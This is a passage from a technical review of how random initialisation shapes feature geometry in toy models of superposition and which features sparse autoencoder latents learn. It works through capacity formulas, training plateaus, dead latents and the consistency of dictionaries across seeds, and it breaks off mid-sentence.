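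The penalties are also hard to compare fairly. In the comparison that keeps ReLU, networks with the L1 penalty had about four times the training error of those with the L2 penalty, so the L1 penalty may have been too strong. And the task rewarded combinations of features, many of which tended to occur together, so some mixing may have been useful.

A more basic problem is that interference measures how much an autoencoder's latents overlap, not how many features each neuron represents. Features can be perpendicular even when every neuron is polysemantic, as in the rotated arrangement in the first section. An L2 penalty may well produce such an arrangement, because it can leave each feature spread over many neurons.

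## What does the starting point decide when features outnumber neurons?

When features outnumber neurons, no choice of starting weights can give every feature its own neuron. The network has to leave some features out, have some share neurons, or do both. The data largely determine how many features the network stores and how much capacity each one gets. The starting weights determine where each feature goes and which other features it overlaps. They can also lead training to stop in an arrangement with a higher loss than necessary.

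### Five features in two dimensions

The standard example, from Elhage and colleagues, has five equally important features and a hidden layer with two dimensions. Their model adds a bias to each output, so it computes ReLU(W Wᵀx + b), and it has no L1 penalty. When the features are rare, the encodings with the lowest loss form a regular pentagon, with 72 degrees between neighbours.

In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) calculated the losses for inputs that contain exactly one feature, at a random strength between 0 and 1. In the best pentagon, each encoding has length 1.17 and each bias is −0.28. Neighbouring encodings have a dot product of about 0.42, so a feature at full strength raises the outputs of its two neighbours to 0.42 − 0.28 = 0.14, when they should be zero. The other two encodings have negative dot products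 with the active feature's encoding, so the ReLU sets their outputs to zero. The loss is 0.016.

The main alternative is a square, which stores four features as two opposite pairs and leaves out the fifth. It reconstructs the four perfectly, but inputs with the fifth feature have an average squared error of 1/3, so the loss is 1/15, or 0.067. Setting the missing feature's output to a constant 0.1 lowers this to 0.057, which is still more than three times the pentagon's loss.

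The data therefore favour a pentagon, but not any particular one. Every rotation has the same loss because no neuron axis is special in this model, and every reordering of the features has the same loss too. With feature 1 fixed at one corner, the other four can be arranged in 24 ways. Mirror images have the same neighbours, so there are 12 distinct sets of neighbours, and any two features are neighbours in half of them. If the random starting weights favour no direction, ordinary gradient descent is equally likely to produce each of the 12. A mention of a dog might slightly raise the output for French in one run and the output for aeroplanes in the next.

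### How much room each feature gets

The capacity of a feature measures the share of a dimension it has to itself:

C_i = ‖W_i‖⁴ / Σ_j (W_i · W_j)²,

where the sum includes feature i. A feature perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1, and a feature with no encoding has a capacity of 0. For an opposite pair of equal length, C_i = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In the pentagon, the lengths cancel and the squared cosines remain:

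C_i = 1/(1 + 2cos²72° + 2cos²144°) = 1/2.5 = 2/5.

The five capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions. So do the four capacities of 1/2 in the square.

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) worked out in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* how a network should divide its capacity among features to minimise the loss. At the optimum, a little extra capacity would lower the loss equally for every feature that shares dimensions. Otherwise, moving capacity between them would lower it further. A feature should get no capacity if even the first increment would lower the loss by less than it does for those features, and a whole dimension if even the last increment lowers it by more. Features should share dimensions only if extra capacity has diminishing returns. If each increment helps more than the one before, every feature should get either a whole dimension or nothing.

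They solved the problem exactly for a network that predicts a weighted sum of squared features, using neurons that square their inputs. Returns diminish in this model only if the features' kurtosis is above 3. If a feature is zero most of the time and otherwise takes a fixed value that is equally often positive or negative, its kurtosis is one divided by the probability that it is present, so sharing requires features that occur in less than a third of inputs. Suppose there are five such features and two neurons, and each feature occurs in a tenth of inputs. If all five have the same weight in the sum, each gets a capacity of 2/5. If one feature's weight changes, that feature gets no capacity when its weight is below about 0.36 times the others' and a whole dimension when it is above 2.4 times.

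These capacities do not determine the weights. In the squaring model, the loss depends only on the features' capacities and the lengths of their encodings, so changing which features overlap does not affect the loss as long as those numbers stay the same.

Scherlis and colleagues also showed that when the capacities add up to the number of dimensions, the features fall into groups, and each feature interferes only with others in its group. Their own model always forms one large group, while the ReLU model forms small ones, such as pairs and pentagons. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) trained 3,200 ReLU models with 1,024 equal features and between 16 and 512 hidden dimensions, and found that the capacities added up to roughly the number of dimensions. Their theory classifies the shapes of the groups by a matrix that stays the same when the features are reordered,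 so it does not determine which features belong to which group. For example, ten equal features in five dimensions can form opposite pairs in 945 ways, all with the same loss. Shi and colleagues point out that the known geometric limits do not predict which arrangement training selects, so even the shapes are hard to predict from geometry alone.

### Which features drop out

If features differ, the data strongly influence which ones the network stores. Elhage and colleagues made one of the five features rarer. The pentagon first deformed, giving that feature less space. Once the feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement switched to a square that left it out.

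A network can drop some features and keep others even when all of them are identical. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the same kind of model on 10,000 equally frequent and equally important features, with an average of 50 present in each input. In narrow layers, the features split into two groups, one with encodings of substantial length and one with encodings close to zero. As the layer widened, more features joined the first group until the network stored all of them.

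They explain the split by comparing the error from leaving out a feature with the error from storing it. Leaving it out adds a fixed amount of error, however wide the layer is. Storing it causes interference, which falls as the layer gets wider. The width at which storing every feature becomes worthwhile grows roughly as E log(n/E), where n is the number of features and E is the average number present. With 10,000 features and an average of 50 present, this width is about 265 times a constant.

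The data thus determine how many of the identical features the network stores, but the starting weights or the random batches of training examples must determine which ones. When Guo and colleagues gave the features unequal frequencies, the network was more likely to encode the more frequent ones. Chance probably matters most for features whose frequency is near the cut-off for being encoded.

### Plateaus and dead ends

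The simplest case in which the start determines the final loss has two features and one hidden neuron. Take the toy autoencoder without biases or an L1 penalty, and let each input contain one feature at full strength. If the two starting weights have opposite signs, the features do not interfere, and the weights grow to 1 and −1. The loss is then zero. If the signs agree, the equations for the feature benefit and interference reduce to

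dw₁/dt = (1 − w₁² − w₂²)w₁ and dw₂/dt = (1 − w₁² − w₂²)w₂.

Both weights grow or shrink by the same factor, so neither changes sign. They stop changing when w₁² + w₂² = 1, where the squared errors over the two inputs add up to 1. Independent random weights have the same sign half the time, so half of all starts end in this poor arrangement. Noise in training could get the network out of it by moving the weights along the curve until one of them crosses zero.

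With more dimensions, two encodings can turn away from each other without passing through zero. This is consistent with Elhage and colleagues' finding that networks with two hidden dimensions were much harder to train than networks with three. Gradient descent had trouble moving between arrangements of different shapes, so they trained each network several times and kept the one with the lowest loss. For a version with ten features of unequal importance and a ReLU on its five hidden neurons, they trained 1,000 networks at each level of sparsity and showed only the best, so their pictures show what is optimal rather than what a typical seed produces.

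Elhage and colleagues also tracked the features' capacities during training. In a network whose features all ended in opposite pairs, the capacities stayed steady for long periods and then jumped, and some features swapped places. The loss dropped suddenly at the same moments. In another experiment, six features in two correlated groups of three had to fit into three dimensions. Training passed through distinct geometric stages, and different runs took different routes. The researchers suspected that the route depended on which arrangement the network was closest to at the end of an earlier stage.

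Training plateaus when the weights come close to a point where the gradient is zero. Chen and colleagues found many such points for six features in two dimensions, and tested which ones the weights approach during training. They started the weights near a square, added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, and trained the networks on 1,000 examples. Only about a quarter of the 30 seeds produced a run that moved from one plateau to another.

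Where those runs ended depended on the biases at the first plateau. A corner of the square can be silent, meaning that its feature has such a negative bias that its output never turns on. A feature without an encoding can be a usable spare if its bias is positive, because its output is then active and training can still act on its encoding. The recorded paths were:

| Silent corners at first | Usable spares at first | Final arrangement | Loss |
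|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Pentagon | 0.069 |
| 2 | 2 | Square | 0.111 |
| 3 | 2 | Square with one silent corner | 0.167 |
| 3 | 1 | Square with two silent corners | 0.222 |

The pattern is simple. Each step used up one spare, which replaced a silent corner if there was one and otherwise became a fifth corner. (Some pentagons later lowered their loss to 0.062 by giving the sixth feature a constant output.)

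A hexagon, which stores all six features, has a loss of only 0.048, but Chen and colleagues never saw a pentagon turn into one. In a pentagon, if the sixth feature has a short encoding and a negative bias, small changes to either don't affect any output, so the loss has zero gradient with respect to both.

Chen and colleagues did find hexagons when they sampled weights at random, in proportion to their probability given the data. With few examples, most samples were pentagons, which occupy more of weight space because they leave the sixth feature's weights free to vary. Hexagons overtook pentagons at between 600 and 700 examples, close to the theoretical prediction of 601. Gradient descent did not switch to the hexagon even with 1,000 examples. Elhage and colleagues had noted that their models do not arrange six independent features as a hexagon. Training that gets stuck could be part of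 the reason, although their setup also allowed features to occur together, which changes the loss.

The researchers started from squares because this makes transitions easier to observe, so their results do not show how often an ordinary random start gets stuck. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) addresses that question in a different model. Networks placed in a poor solution took a long time to leave it. Under the same settings, networks with random starting weights quickly reached the best solution even though the poor one still existed, so a poor solution matters only if the starting weights lead to it.

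The paper attributes the late escapes to noise from random batches, whose strength is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. In the standard theory, the expected wait before an escape grows exponentially with the ratio of barrier height to noise strength. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) tested a related law on 60 toy models of superposition, with inconclusive results. Minima that are flat in several directions, such as a pentagon whose sixth feature can vary freely, complicate this theory. *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells* (2026) extends it to such minima, where the shape of the minimum affects how long training stays there.

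### What a penalty changes

An L1 penalty on the hidden activations favours encodings along the neuron axes, but it has little effect on the angle of a pentagon. For five encodings of length 1, the total penalty is 6.31λ when one encoding lies on a neuron axis and 6.39λ at the worst angle, a difference of about 1%. For a square, the total ranges from 4λ to 5.66λ.

A weak penalty therefore turns the pentagon to one of 20 equally good angles. For each angle, there are 24 ways to place the other features, and the seed determines which of the resulting 480 arrangements the network learns. In each arrangement, one neuron responds to all five features and the other to four, so the penalty does not make the neurons monosemantic.

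A stronger penalty changes which features the network stores. Averaged over inputs of random strength, the penalty is about 0.74λ for the best pentagon and 0.4λ for a square on the axes. When these are added to the losses that Chen and colleagues calculated, the square has the lower total if λ exceeds about 0.12 and the lengths of the encodings stay the same. The network then has to drop one of the five features, and since all five are equal, the choice is random.

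*Superposition, Phase Diagrams, and Regularization* maps the effect of a different penalty, λ(w₁² + w₂²), on the weights themselves. The network has two features and one hidden dimension. If the features are equally important and each is present with probability p, its formulas simplify to:

| Weights | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2p/3 |
| (1, 0) | p/3 + λ |
| (1, −1) | p²/3 + 2λ |

Sharing has the lowest loss when λ is below p(1 − p)/3. For features present in a tenth of inputs (p = 0.1), that limit is 0.03. Storing only one feature is best when λ is between 0.03 and 0.033, and storing neither is best above 0.033. For features present in one input out of a hundred (p = 0.01), the limit for sharing is 0.0033. Trained networks followed roughly the same pattern, with more noise.

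This penalty affects rare features most because it applies to a weight on every input, while the weight is useful only when its feature is present. An L1 penalty on activations, like the benefit, applies only when a feature is present. With that penalty, sharing a neuron in the same two-feature network with weights of 1 and −1 remains worthwhile up to a λ of about 2/3 for both frequencies. Results for one kind of penalty may therefore not hold for the other.

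### Features that occur together

Everything so far about interchangeable neighbours assumes that features are independent. When features are correlated, the data also influence which ones end up next to each other. Elhage and colleagues found that features that occur together tend to get perpendicular encodings if there is room, and otherwise lie side by side. Features that never occur together tend to become opposite pairs.

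In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder on real text to record which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage. Because "December" and "Christmas" often appear together, the network can use one as evidence for the other, so overlap between their encodings improves the reconstruction. With 200 hidden dimensions, words with related meanings formed clear clusters. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay. Keeping the encodings long enough to filter out interference requires a total squared length of about one per feature, whereas relying on correlations requires only about one per hidden dimension, so weight decay favours relying on correlations.

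The number of hidden dimensions matters too. In a smaller test with 12 features whose correlations followed a circle, the encodings formed a circle when there were fewer than six hidden dimensions and opposite pairs when there were six to ten.

In the text experiment, the names of the months also formed a circle. Twelve independent features could go around a circle in almost 20 million different orders, not counting rotations and mirror images, but the correlations between the months favour the calendar order. The starting weights still determine how the circle is rotated in the hidden layer.

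Correlations between features also make it harder to detect polysemantic neurons by comparing training runs. The method would work if chance alone decided which features share a neuron, because the combinations would then differ between runs. Elhage and colleagues raised this idea but cautioned that correlations strongly influence the groupings. Two runs may therefore mix the same features, and a neuron that reappears with every seed could still be polysemantic.

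## Which latent of a sparse autoencoder learns which feature?

Like neurons, the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) start out interchangeable, so chance partly determines which latent learns which feature.

In the best case, chance decides only the order of the latents. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves this for an SAE with as many latents as features and the same weights in its encoder and decoder. If an input almost never contains two features, and no two feature directions have a positive dot product, the lowest-error weights are unique except for the order of the latents, and they recover every feature exactly. When features occur together, even the lowest-error weights can lose some of them, because features that share a dimension with opposite signs partly cancel, as in the toy autoencoder.

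These results describe the best possible weights. Whether training reaches them depends on how the latents compete.

### How latents compete

Each latent has an encoder direction, which determines how strongly it activates on an input, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation. Like a ReLU neuron, a latent learns nothing from an input on which it is inactive.

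Suppose that an input consists of a single feature v of length 1, and that a latent uses the same unit vector w as its encoder and decoder direction. Its activation is the cosine c between w and v. If c is positive and no other latent is active, the squared error is 1 − c², and gradient descent on the direction of w changes the cosine at the rate

dc/dt = 2c(1 − c²).

A small positive match therefore grows almost exponentially at first, and c then approaches 1. A latent with a negative match stays off and does not change.

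If this equation alone governed learning, every latent with a positive match would end up representing the same feature. The competition seen in Wang's networks prevents this, because the first neuron to learn a feature removes the error that would have led others to learn it. How many latents learn before that happens depends on the type of SAE.

In an SAE with a ReLU and no initial biases, about half of all latents are active on any input at the start of training. An L1 penalty then reduces their activations. If a single latent has cosine similarity c with a feature of strength a, the activation that minimises the total loss is ca − λ/2, where λ is the strength of the penalty. The penalty therefore switches the latent off if ca is below λ/2, regardless of the other latents.

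A TopK SAE keeps the k largest activations on each input and sets the rest to zero, rather than applying a penalty. A latent therefore learns from an input only if its activation is among the k largest. With k = 64 and 16,384 latents, only 0.4% of them learn from any one input. If k were 1, a latent with a cosine of 0.14 would learn nothing from an input on which another latent had a cosine of 0.15.

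The two methods also treat duplicate latents differently. If two latents point exactly at the same feature and each activates at half strength, their total L1 penalty is the same as for one latent at full strength. In a TopK SAE, the duplicate takes one of the k places, which another latent could use to reduce the error further.

Many training procedures relax the competition at first, which gives weak matches time to grow. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, start their TopK transcoders with k = 256 and lower it to its final value during training. For their JumpReLU transcoders, in which each latent outputs zero until its input exceeds its own learned threshold, they raise the sparsity penalty gradually from zero.

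### The size of the head start

In 768 dimensions, the width of the smallest GPT-2 model, the cosine between two random directions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√768, or 0.036. Among 16,384 random encoder directions, the best match to a given feature has a cosine of a little under 0.15, about four standard deviations above the mean, so it is still about 82 degrees away from the feature. The second-best match has a cosine that is, on average, less than 0.01 lower.

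Adding latents barely improves the expected best match. Doubling their number raises it from about 0.144 to 0.150, and reaching about 0.288 would take more than a quadrillion latents.

Other features in the same input can easily outweigh such a small initial advantage. If an input contains 20 features of equal strength in unrelated directions, the other 19 change a latent's activation by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 0.16 times the strength of one feature. On a single input, a latent that happens to match the other features may therefore activate more strongly than the best-matched latent. The best-matched latent's advantage shows only over many inputs that contain the feature, because the other features vary between them.

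The latent that best matches one feature may match another feature even better. Suppose there are M latents and n features, and the initial matches are roughly independent. For a given feature, the probability of this conflict is then about n/(M + n), or one half when M = n. When M is much larger than n, the expected number of features with a conflict is about n²/M, which falls below one only when M exceeds n². Collisions in the toy autoencoder followed the same quadratic rule. In a sparse autoencoder, though, an initial conflict may not last, because the latent can turn towards one feature while a different latent learns the other.

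### When recovery is guaranteed

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, worked out conditions under which random starting weights are good enough for an SAE to recover every feature. In their data model, each activation vector x is a sum of a few features,

x = h₁v₁ + … + h_nv_n,

where at most s of the strengths h_i are nonzero and none is negative. The number of features n can exceed the number of dimensions d. The feature vectors have independent, normally distributed entries, so they are nearly perpendicular and about √d long. All features must be roughly equally common, and no feature may accompany another too often. Among the inputs that contain one feature, the share that also contain a particular second feature must be well below 1/√n, or 1% for 10,000 features.

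The latents start as random vectors w of length 1, so the dot product of a latent and a feature is approximately a draw from a standard normal distribution. The proof needs each feature i to have its own latent that satisfies two conditions:

- The latent matches its feature well: w · v_i ≥ (1 − ε)√(2 log(M/n)).
- It matches every other feature j only weakly: |w · v_j| ≤ (1 + ε)√(4 log n).

Here ε is a small constant. Both expressions come from the size of the largest of many normal draws. For the match with feature i to exceed the limit on all the others, log(M/n) must be greater than 2 log n, so M must be greater than n³. An SAE with 16,384 latents would meet this requirement for at most 25 features. The n³ requirement is larger than the n² estimated above because the proof uses cautious bounds that hold for all features at once.

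A negative bias b then makes each latent selective. It is active only when w · x exceeds |b|, which happens on a fraction p of inputs. Suppose that a feature often appears with a strength of at least h. To activate its latent without help from other features, it needs h(w · v_i) to exceed |b|. Combining this with the first condition gives the main requirement on the width,

M ≥ n exp(b²/(2h²)), apart from the small correction ε.

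A more negative bias makes latents more selective but requires many more of them, because a latent must then match a feature more closely at initialisation to learn it. Strong features need far fewer latents than weak ones.

If these conditions hold, Chen and colleagues proved that with high probability, every feature ends up with at least one latent whose cosine to it approaches 1 as the problem grows, and that this takes only a constant number of training steps. The speed comes from averaging. Among the inputs that activate a latent, its own feature appears repeatedly while the others vary and largely cancel out. With noise and constant factors left out, and a very large step size, one step changes the cosine α between a latent and its feature according to

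1/α_new ≈ 1 + (p/(fd)) · 1/α_old,

where f is the share of inputs that contain the feature. With d = 768, f = 0.001 and p = 0.005, a cosine of 0.144 would rise to about 0.96 in a single step.

The equation also explains why the best p depends on the feature. If latents activate too often, unrelated inputs dilute the feature. If they activate less often than the feature occurs, they miss some of the inputs that contain it. According to the theory, a feature that occurs in a fraction f of inputs is best learned by latents with p above f and below roughly √f, or below df if that is smaller.

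In the proof, the bias is fixed, but the practical method, bias adaptation, adjusts each latent's bias to meet a target activation frequency. Every 50 training steps, it lowers the bias of latents that are active too often and raises the bias of those that are almost never active, keeping all biases between −1 and 0. Because real features differ in frequency, the full version divides the latents into groups with different targets. By default there are ten groups, with targets from one input in ten to one in a thousand. In the work of Jermyn and colleagues, the negative biases decayed at the same rate for every neuron, however often it was active.

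The proof ignores competition between latents. It assumes that each latent contributes too little to the output to affect how the others train, so several latents can learn the same feature while a poorly matched feature gets none. The proof therefore needs a very large pool of latents. One simulation had 384 features, three per input, and latents that were active on 1% of inputs. The formula would require more than a million latents in this setting, but the experiments used at most 1,152. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to competition.

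So the theorem shows that a good enough start is sufficient, not that it is necessary. When the theorem's other assumptions failed in the simulations, recovery suffered. It fell sharply as co-occurrence approached the 1/√n limit. When half the features were less than about a third as common as the rest, an SAE with a single target frequency recovered far fewer of them. The version with groups still recovered a fair share of features that were a tenth as common as the others.

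Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a similar test without any guarantee about the initialisation. They placed 3,200 random features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 present in each input, and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents. The best initial match to a feature is about 0.35, much better than in 768 dimensions. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, which selects the largest activations across a batch of inputs instead of for each input, recovered only three. JumpReLU also recovered almost none, yet BatchTopK and JumpReLU both explained about 67% of the variance in the data.

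The type of competition can therefore matter more than the starting weights. The researchers suggest that a strict limit on every input gives training fewer ways to reduce the error without finding the features. How often a feature occurs also matters. When some features were thousands of times more common than others, the TopK SAE recovered 43% of all features and the other types recovered 7–9%, mostly the common ones.

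### Latents that never get going

A latent that is never active, called a dead latent, can stay that way for the rest of training. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trained identical SAEs on different models. They found almost no dead latents on GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules.

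They traced most of the difference to the average activation vector, μ. At the start, a latent's input before the nonlinearity is

w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ).

Only the second term depends on the input. Suppose one dimension is always about 1,000 while the others vary by about 1. A latent with a weight of +0.01 on that dimension gets a constant boost of about 10 and is active on every input, while a latent with a weight of −0.01 is never active. In such a model, whether a latent activates depends on its random alignment with μ and hardly at all on how well it matches any feature.

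The severity of the problem depends on γ, the length of μ divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. Simon and colleagues derived the expected share of latents that are dead before training begins. For 100,000 sample inputs, it is Φ(−4.26/γ) with a ReLU, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With TopK, it is about Φ(t − 4.26/γ), where t depends on the share of latents that can be active. For k = 64 and 8,192 latents, t is 2.42, which gives:

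| γ | Dead at the start with ReLU | Dead at the start with TopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| Very large | 50% | 99.2% |

AlphaFold3 has a γ of about 15, and 98% of its latents were dead at the start. Across 454 combinations of models and layers, the rank correlation between γ and the initial death rate was 0.82 for ReLU and 0.89 for TopK.

Subtracting μ from the activations before training prevents most of these deaths. It reduced the initial death rate from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3, and from 83% to almost zero on ESM3, a protein model. An SAE can also learn to subtract the mean through its own bias, but at high γ this was so slow that 75–90% of latents were still dead after two million steps.

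Other remedies improve the weights of individual latents. A common one is to initialise the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent writes in the direction it reads. A latent that responds to dogs then adds back a little of what it detected, whereas with independent random directions it would add something unrelated to the output, which on average increases the error. This makes the best initial match useful from the first step, although it doesn't make the match any closer.

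Resampling reinitialises dead latents. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes a version that picks one random input for each dead latent and computes the part of that input that the SAE fails to reconstruct. It scales this error to length 1, uses it as the latent's decoder direction, sets the encoder to 0.1 times the same vector and resets the bias to zero. If the error consists of four unrelated features of equal strength, the new latent has a cosine of 0.5 with each, far above the 0.15 expected from the best of 16,384 random latents. Which latent gets which features still depends on chance, but now through the choice of input.

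An auxiliary loss works continuously instead. It trains the dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error, so they receive a gradient even though they take no part in the ordinary output. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) tested one on SAEs with 9,216 latents, trained on text embeddings from a Gemini model. With k = 64 latents active at once, the auxiliary loss reduced the average number of dead latents from 2,713 to 38, though results varied a lot between the three seeds, and the margin of error was 116. Weakening the competition by raising k to 256 also helped, reducing the number of dead latents to 374 without the auxiliary loss.

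These methods don't always keep latents alive, and a latent that stays alive may still not learn a feature. Simon and colleagues found that an auxiliary loss speeds up the recovery of latents that lose the TopK competition, but not of latents whose input is always negative. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark with artificial data, the number of dead latents rose when only 15 could be active at once, despite an auxiliary loss. Many of them did activate, but too rarely to count as alive, which suggests that training had settled into a poor solution.

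### How far latents travel

If training finds features that exist independently of the starting weights, latents should end up far from where they began. A latent whose initial cosine with its eventual feature is at most 0.15 has to turn by more than 80 degrees to point straight at that feature.

Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two TopK transcoders with about 262,000 latents on one MLP layer of Gemma 3 4B, an open language model, and compared each latent's encoder direction with its random starting direction. Latents that closely matched a single neuron of the layer, in both encoder and decoder, had a median cosine of about zero with their starting directions. The other latents had a median of 0.48, and their cosines were spread almost evenly over the whole range, with many above 0.8. The neuron-like latents were also active more often, but this did not fully explain the difference.

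Most latents in these transcoders still show traces of their random initialisation after training. This fits the finding that latents that don't resemble any neuron tend to differ between seeds.

The cosine between a latent's initial and final encoder weights depends on the size of the initial weights, so a cosine of 0.48 does not mean that the latent has learned little. These encoder vectors started with a length of 0.58. If training adds a component of length 1.05 at right angles to the initial vector, the cosine is 0.48. With a starting length of 0.1, the same addition would give a cosine of 0.09, and the final direction would appear almost unrelated to the initial one.

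But the scale of the starting weights is not the whole explanation. Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained a JumpReLU transcoder with the same starting length of 0.58, and most of its live latents turned far from their starting directions, whether or not they resembled neurons. Only the dead latents were still spread over the whole range. This transcoder used different training code and a different sparsity penalty, and they had saved the starting weights of only one such run, so it isn't clear which difference matters. Evidently, though, transcoder latents don't always stay near their starting directions.

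A smaller starting scale has a drawback too, because it can leave many latents nearly unused. JumpReLU encoder vectors normally start shorter when there are more latents. With a million latents, 66% of those unlike any neuron ended up with almost no influence on the output, while none of the neuron-like latents did. The TopK transcoders, which started with larger weights, kept nearly all their latents active.

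### Starting from neurons

If a latent's starting direction affects what it learns, a better starting direction might lead to a better result. Shabalin and Piotrowski tried starting each latent's encoder at the input direction of a randomly chosen neuron, with 10% noise, and setting all decoder weights to zero. Starting the decoder at zero avoids unrelated output directions, because each latent's first update moves its decoder towards whatever is missing from the output when that latent is active.

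With this neuron initialisation, the share of latents whose encoder had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with at least one neuron rose from 11% to 92%. Training reached the same loss sooner, and fewer latents died.

The 92% is weaker evidence than it seems, because much of the alignment may be left over from the start of training. The layer has 10,240 neurons, and each counts twice because positive and negative activations have different input directions. With 262,000 latents, about 13 start near each of these directions. Latents with random starts kept a median cosine of 0.48 to their starting direction, which corresponds to a turn of about 61 degrees. When Shabalin and Piotrowski required both the encoder and the decoder to match the same neuron, 69% of the latents in one such transcoder did not qualify.

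The experiment does show that the loss doesn't determine the encoder, since random starts and neuron starts reach the same loss with very different encoders. The networks of Jermyn and colleagues similarly reached the same loss with monosemantic or polysemantic neurons. Neuron initialisation could be sensible if neurons describe the layer well, but the resulting alignment isn't evidence that they do.

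### SAEs held near their random directions

Korznikov and colleagues asked whether it matters if latents move away from their random starting directions. They noticed that a JumpReLU SAE explained 80% of the variance after only 5% of the training steps, when most decoder directions had barely moved, and 86% by the end of training. They then trained SAEs whose decoder directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions, and others with the decoder or the encoder fixed.

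The main tests used BatchTopK SAEs on a layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents, of which an average of 160 were active per input. Probing measures how well the most relevant latent, or the best five, can classify texts by properties such as topic or sentiment. Guessing scores 0.5. Editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a word, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others.

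| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder within 0.8 of its start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model describe what activates each latent and tested how well the description predicted the latent's activations. Fully trained SAEs scored 0.90, and those held near their initial values scored 0.88.

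One argument is that latents held near random directions can't have found the model's features. The chance that a given feature has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any starting direction is less than one in 10³⁰⁰, so no latent could line up with it exactly.

A cosine of 0.8 still lets a direction turn by 37 degrees, so a latent that starts at right angles to a feature can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. That is a much better match than 0.15, and it could easily be enough for useful reconstruction. A stricter test required the decoders to keep a cosine of 0.95, which limits the same latent to about 0.31. The variance explained fell to 0.69, but probing with one latent still scored 0.64 and editing 0.68.

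Training could also change the encoder in these SAEs. Probing and the description test depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder controls, so a latent can learn to recognise a feature even if its decoder points somewhere else. Fixing the encoder tests more strictly whether recognition has to be learned. SAEs with a fixed encoder did worse on every measure, and only about 30% of their latents scored above 0.7 on the description test. They still did better than guessing, probably because some of 73,728 random directions will correlate with almost any broad topic.

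The SAE held near its start lost more than a third of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing with five latents, but lost nothing on editing. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not as proof that SAEs fail. A high score on these tests is weak evidence that training found a latent's direction, because the latent may have largely kept its random starting direction.

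## How much of a learned dictionary changes with the random seed?

Researchers can test more directly how much latents depend on their starting weights by training the same SAE twice with different seeds. They then usually compare the two dictionaries, meaning the sets of decoder directions. The dictionaries may differ only in the order of their latents, which is harmless, so researchers have to match up the latents before they can detect real differences.

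### Matching latents

The simplest method pairs each latent of one SAE with the latent of the other whose decoder direction has the highest cosine similarity to it. Most studies count the pair as a match if the similarity is at least 0.7, an angle of at most about 46 degrees. This is a lenient standard for saying two directions represent the same feature, but it is far above the roughly 0.15 that the best of 16,384 random directions reaches in 768 dimensions.

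This method lets several latents match the same partner. Suppose one SAE has two nearly identical latents for dogs, while the other has one for dogs and one for French. Both dog latents in the first SAE match the single dog latent in the second, so the first SAE seems to agree completely with the second. The Hungarian algorithm avoids this by finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, which pairs one of the two dog latents with the French latent at low similarity. In practice, the two methods give almost the same results for large SAEs.

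### Two seeds, then nine

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the seed for the starting weights. They paired latents across SAEs twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared only if both pairings matched the same two latents, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

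By this standard, TopK SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, shared 30% of their features. SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on a layer of the much smaller Pythia 160M, shared 42%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on that Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. That share fell slowly as they added seeds, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the trend best.

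The overlap shrank when the SAEs had more latents or allowed more of them to be active at once, and it grew with longer training. Small dictionaries can overlap much more. Shi and colleagues cite a result by Leask and colleagues in which 94% of the latents in a 3,072-latent SAE had a match in a second SAE when only the decoders were compared.

Many of the latents without counterparts are easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a short description predicted with 87% accuracy when it was active. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 to it and responded to something else. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up a model's activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

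### Ninety-six seeds

Comparing two SAEs can show whether a latent reappeared once, but not how likely it is to reappear. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, therefore trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, of which 64 could be active at once, and was trained on a billion tokens (words or pieces of words). All received the same data in the same order, so they differed only in their starting weights.

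One SAE serves as the anchor. The reappearance probability of its latent i is estimated as

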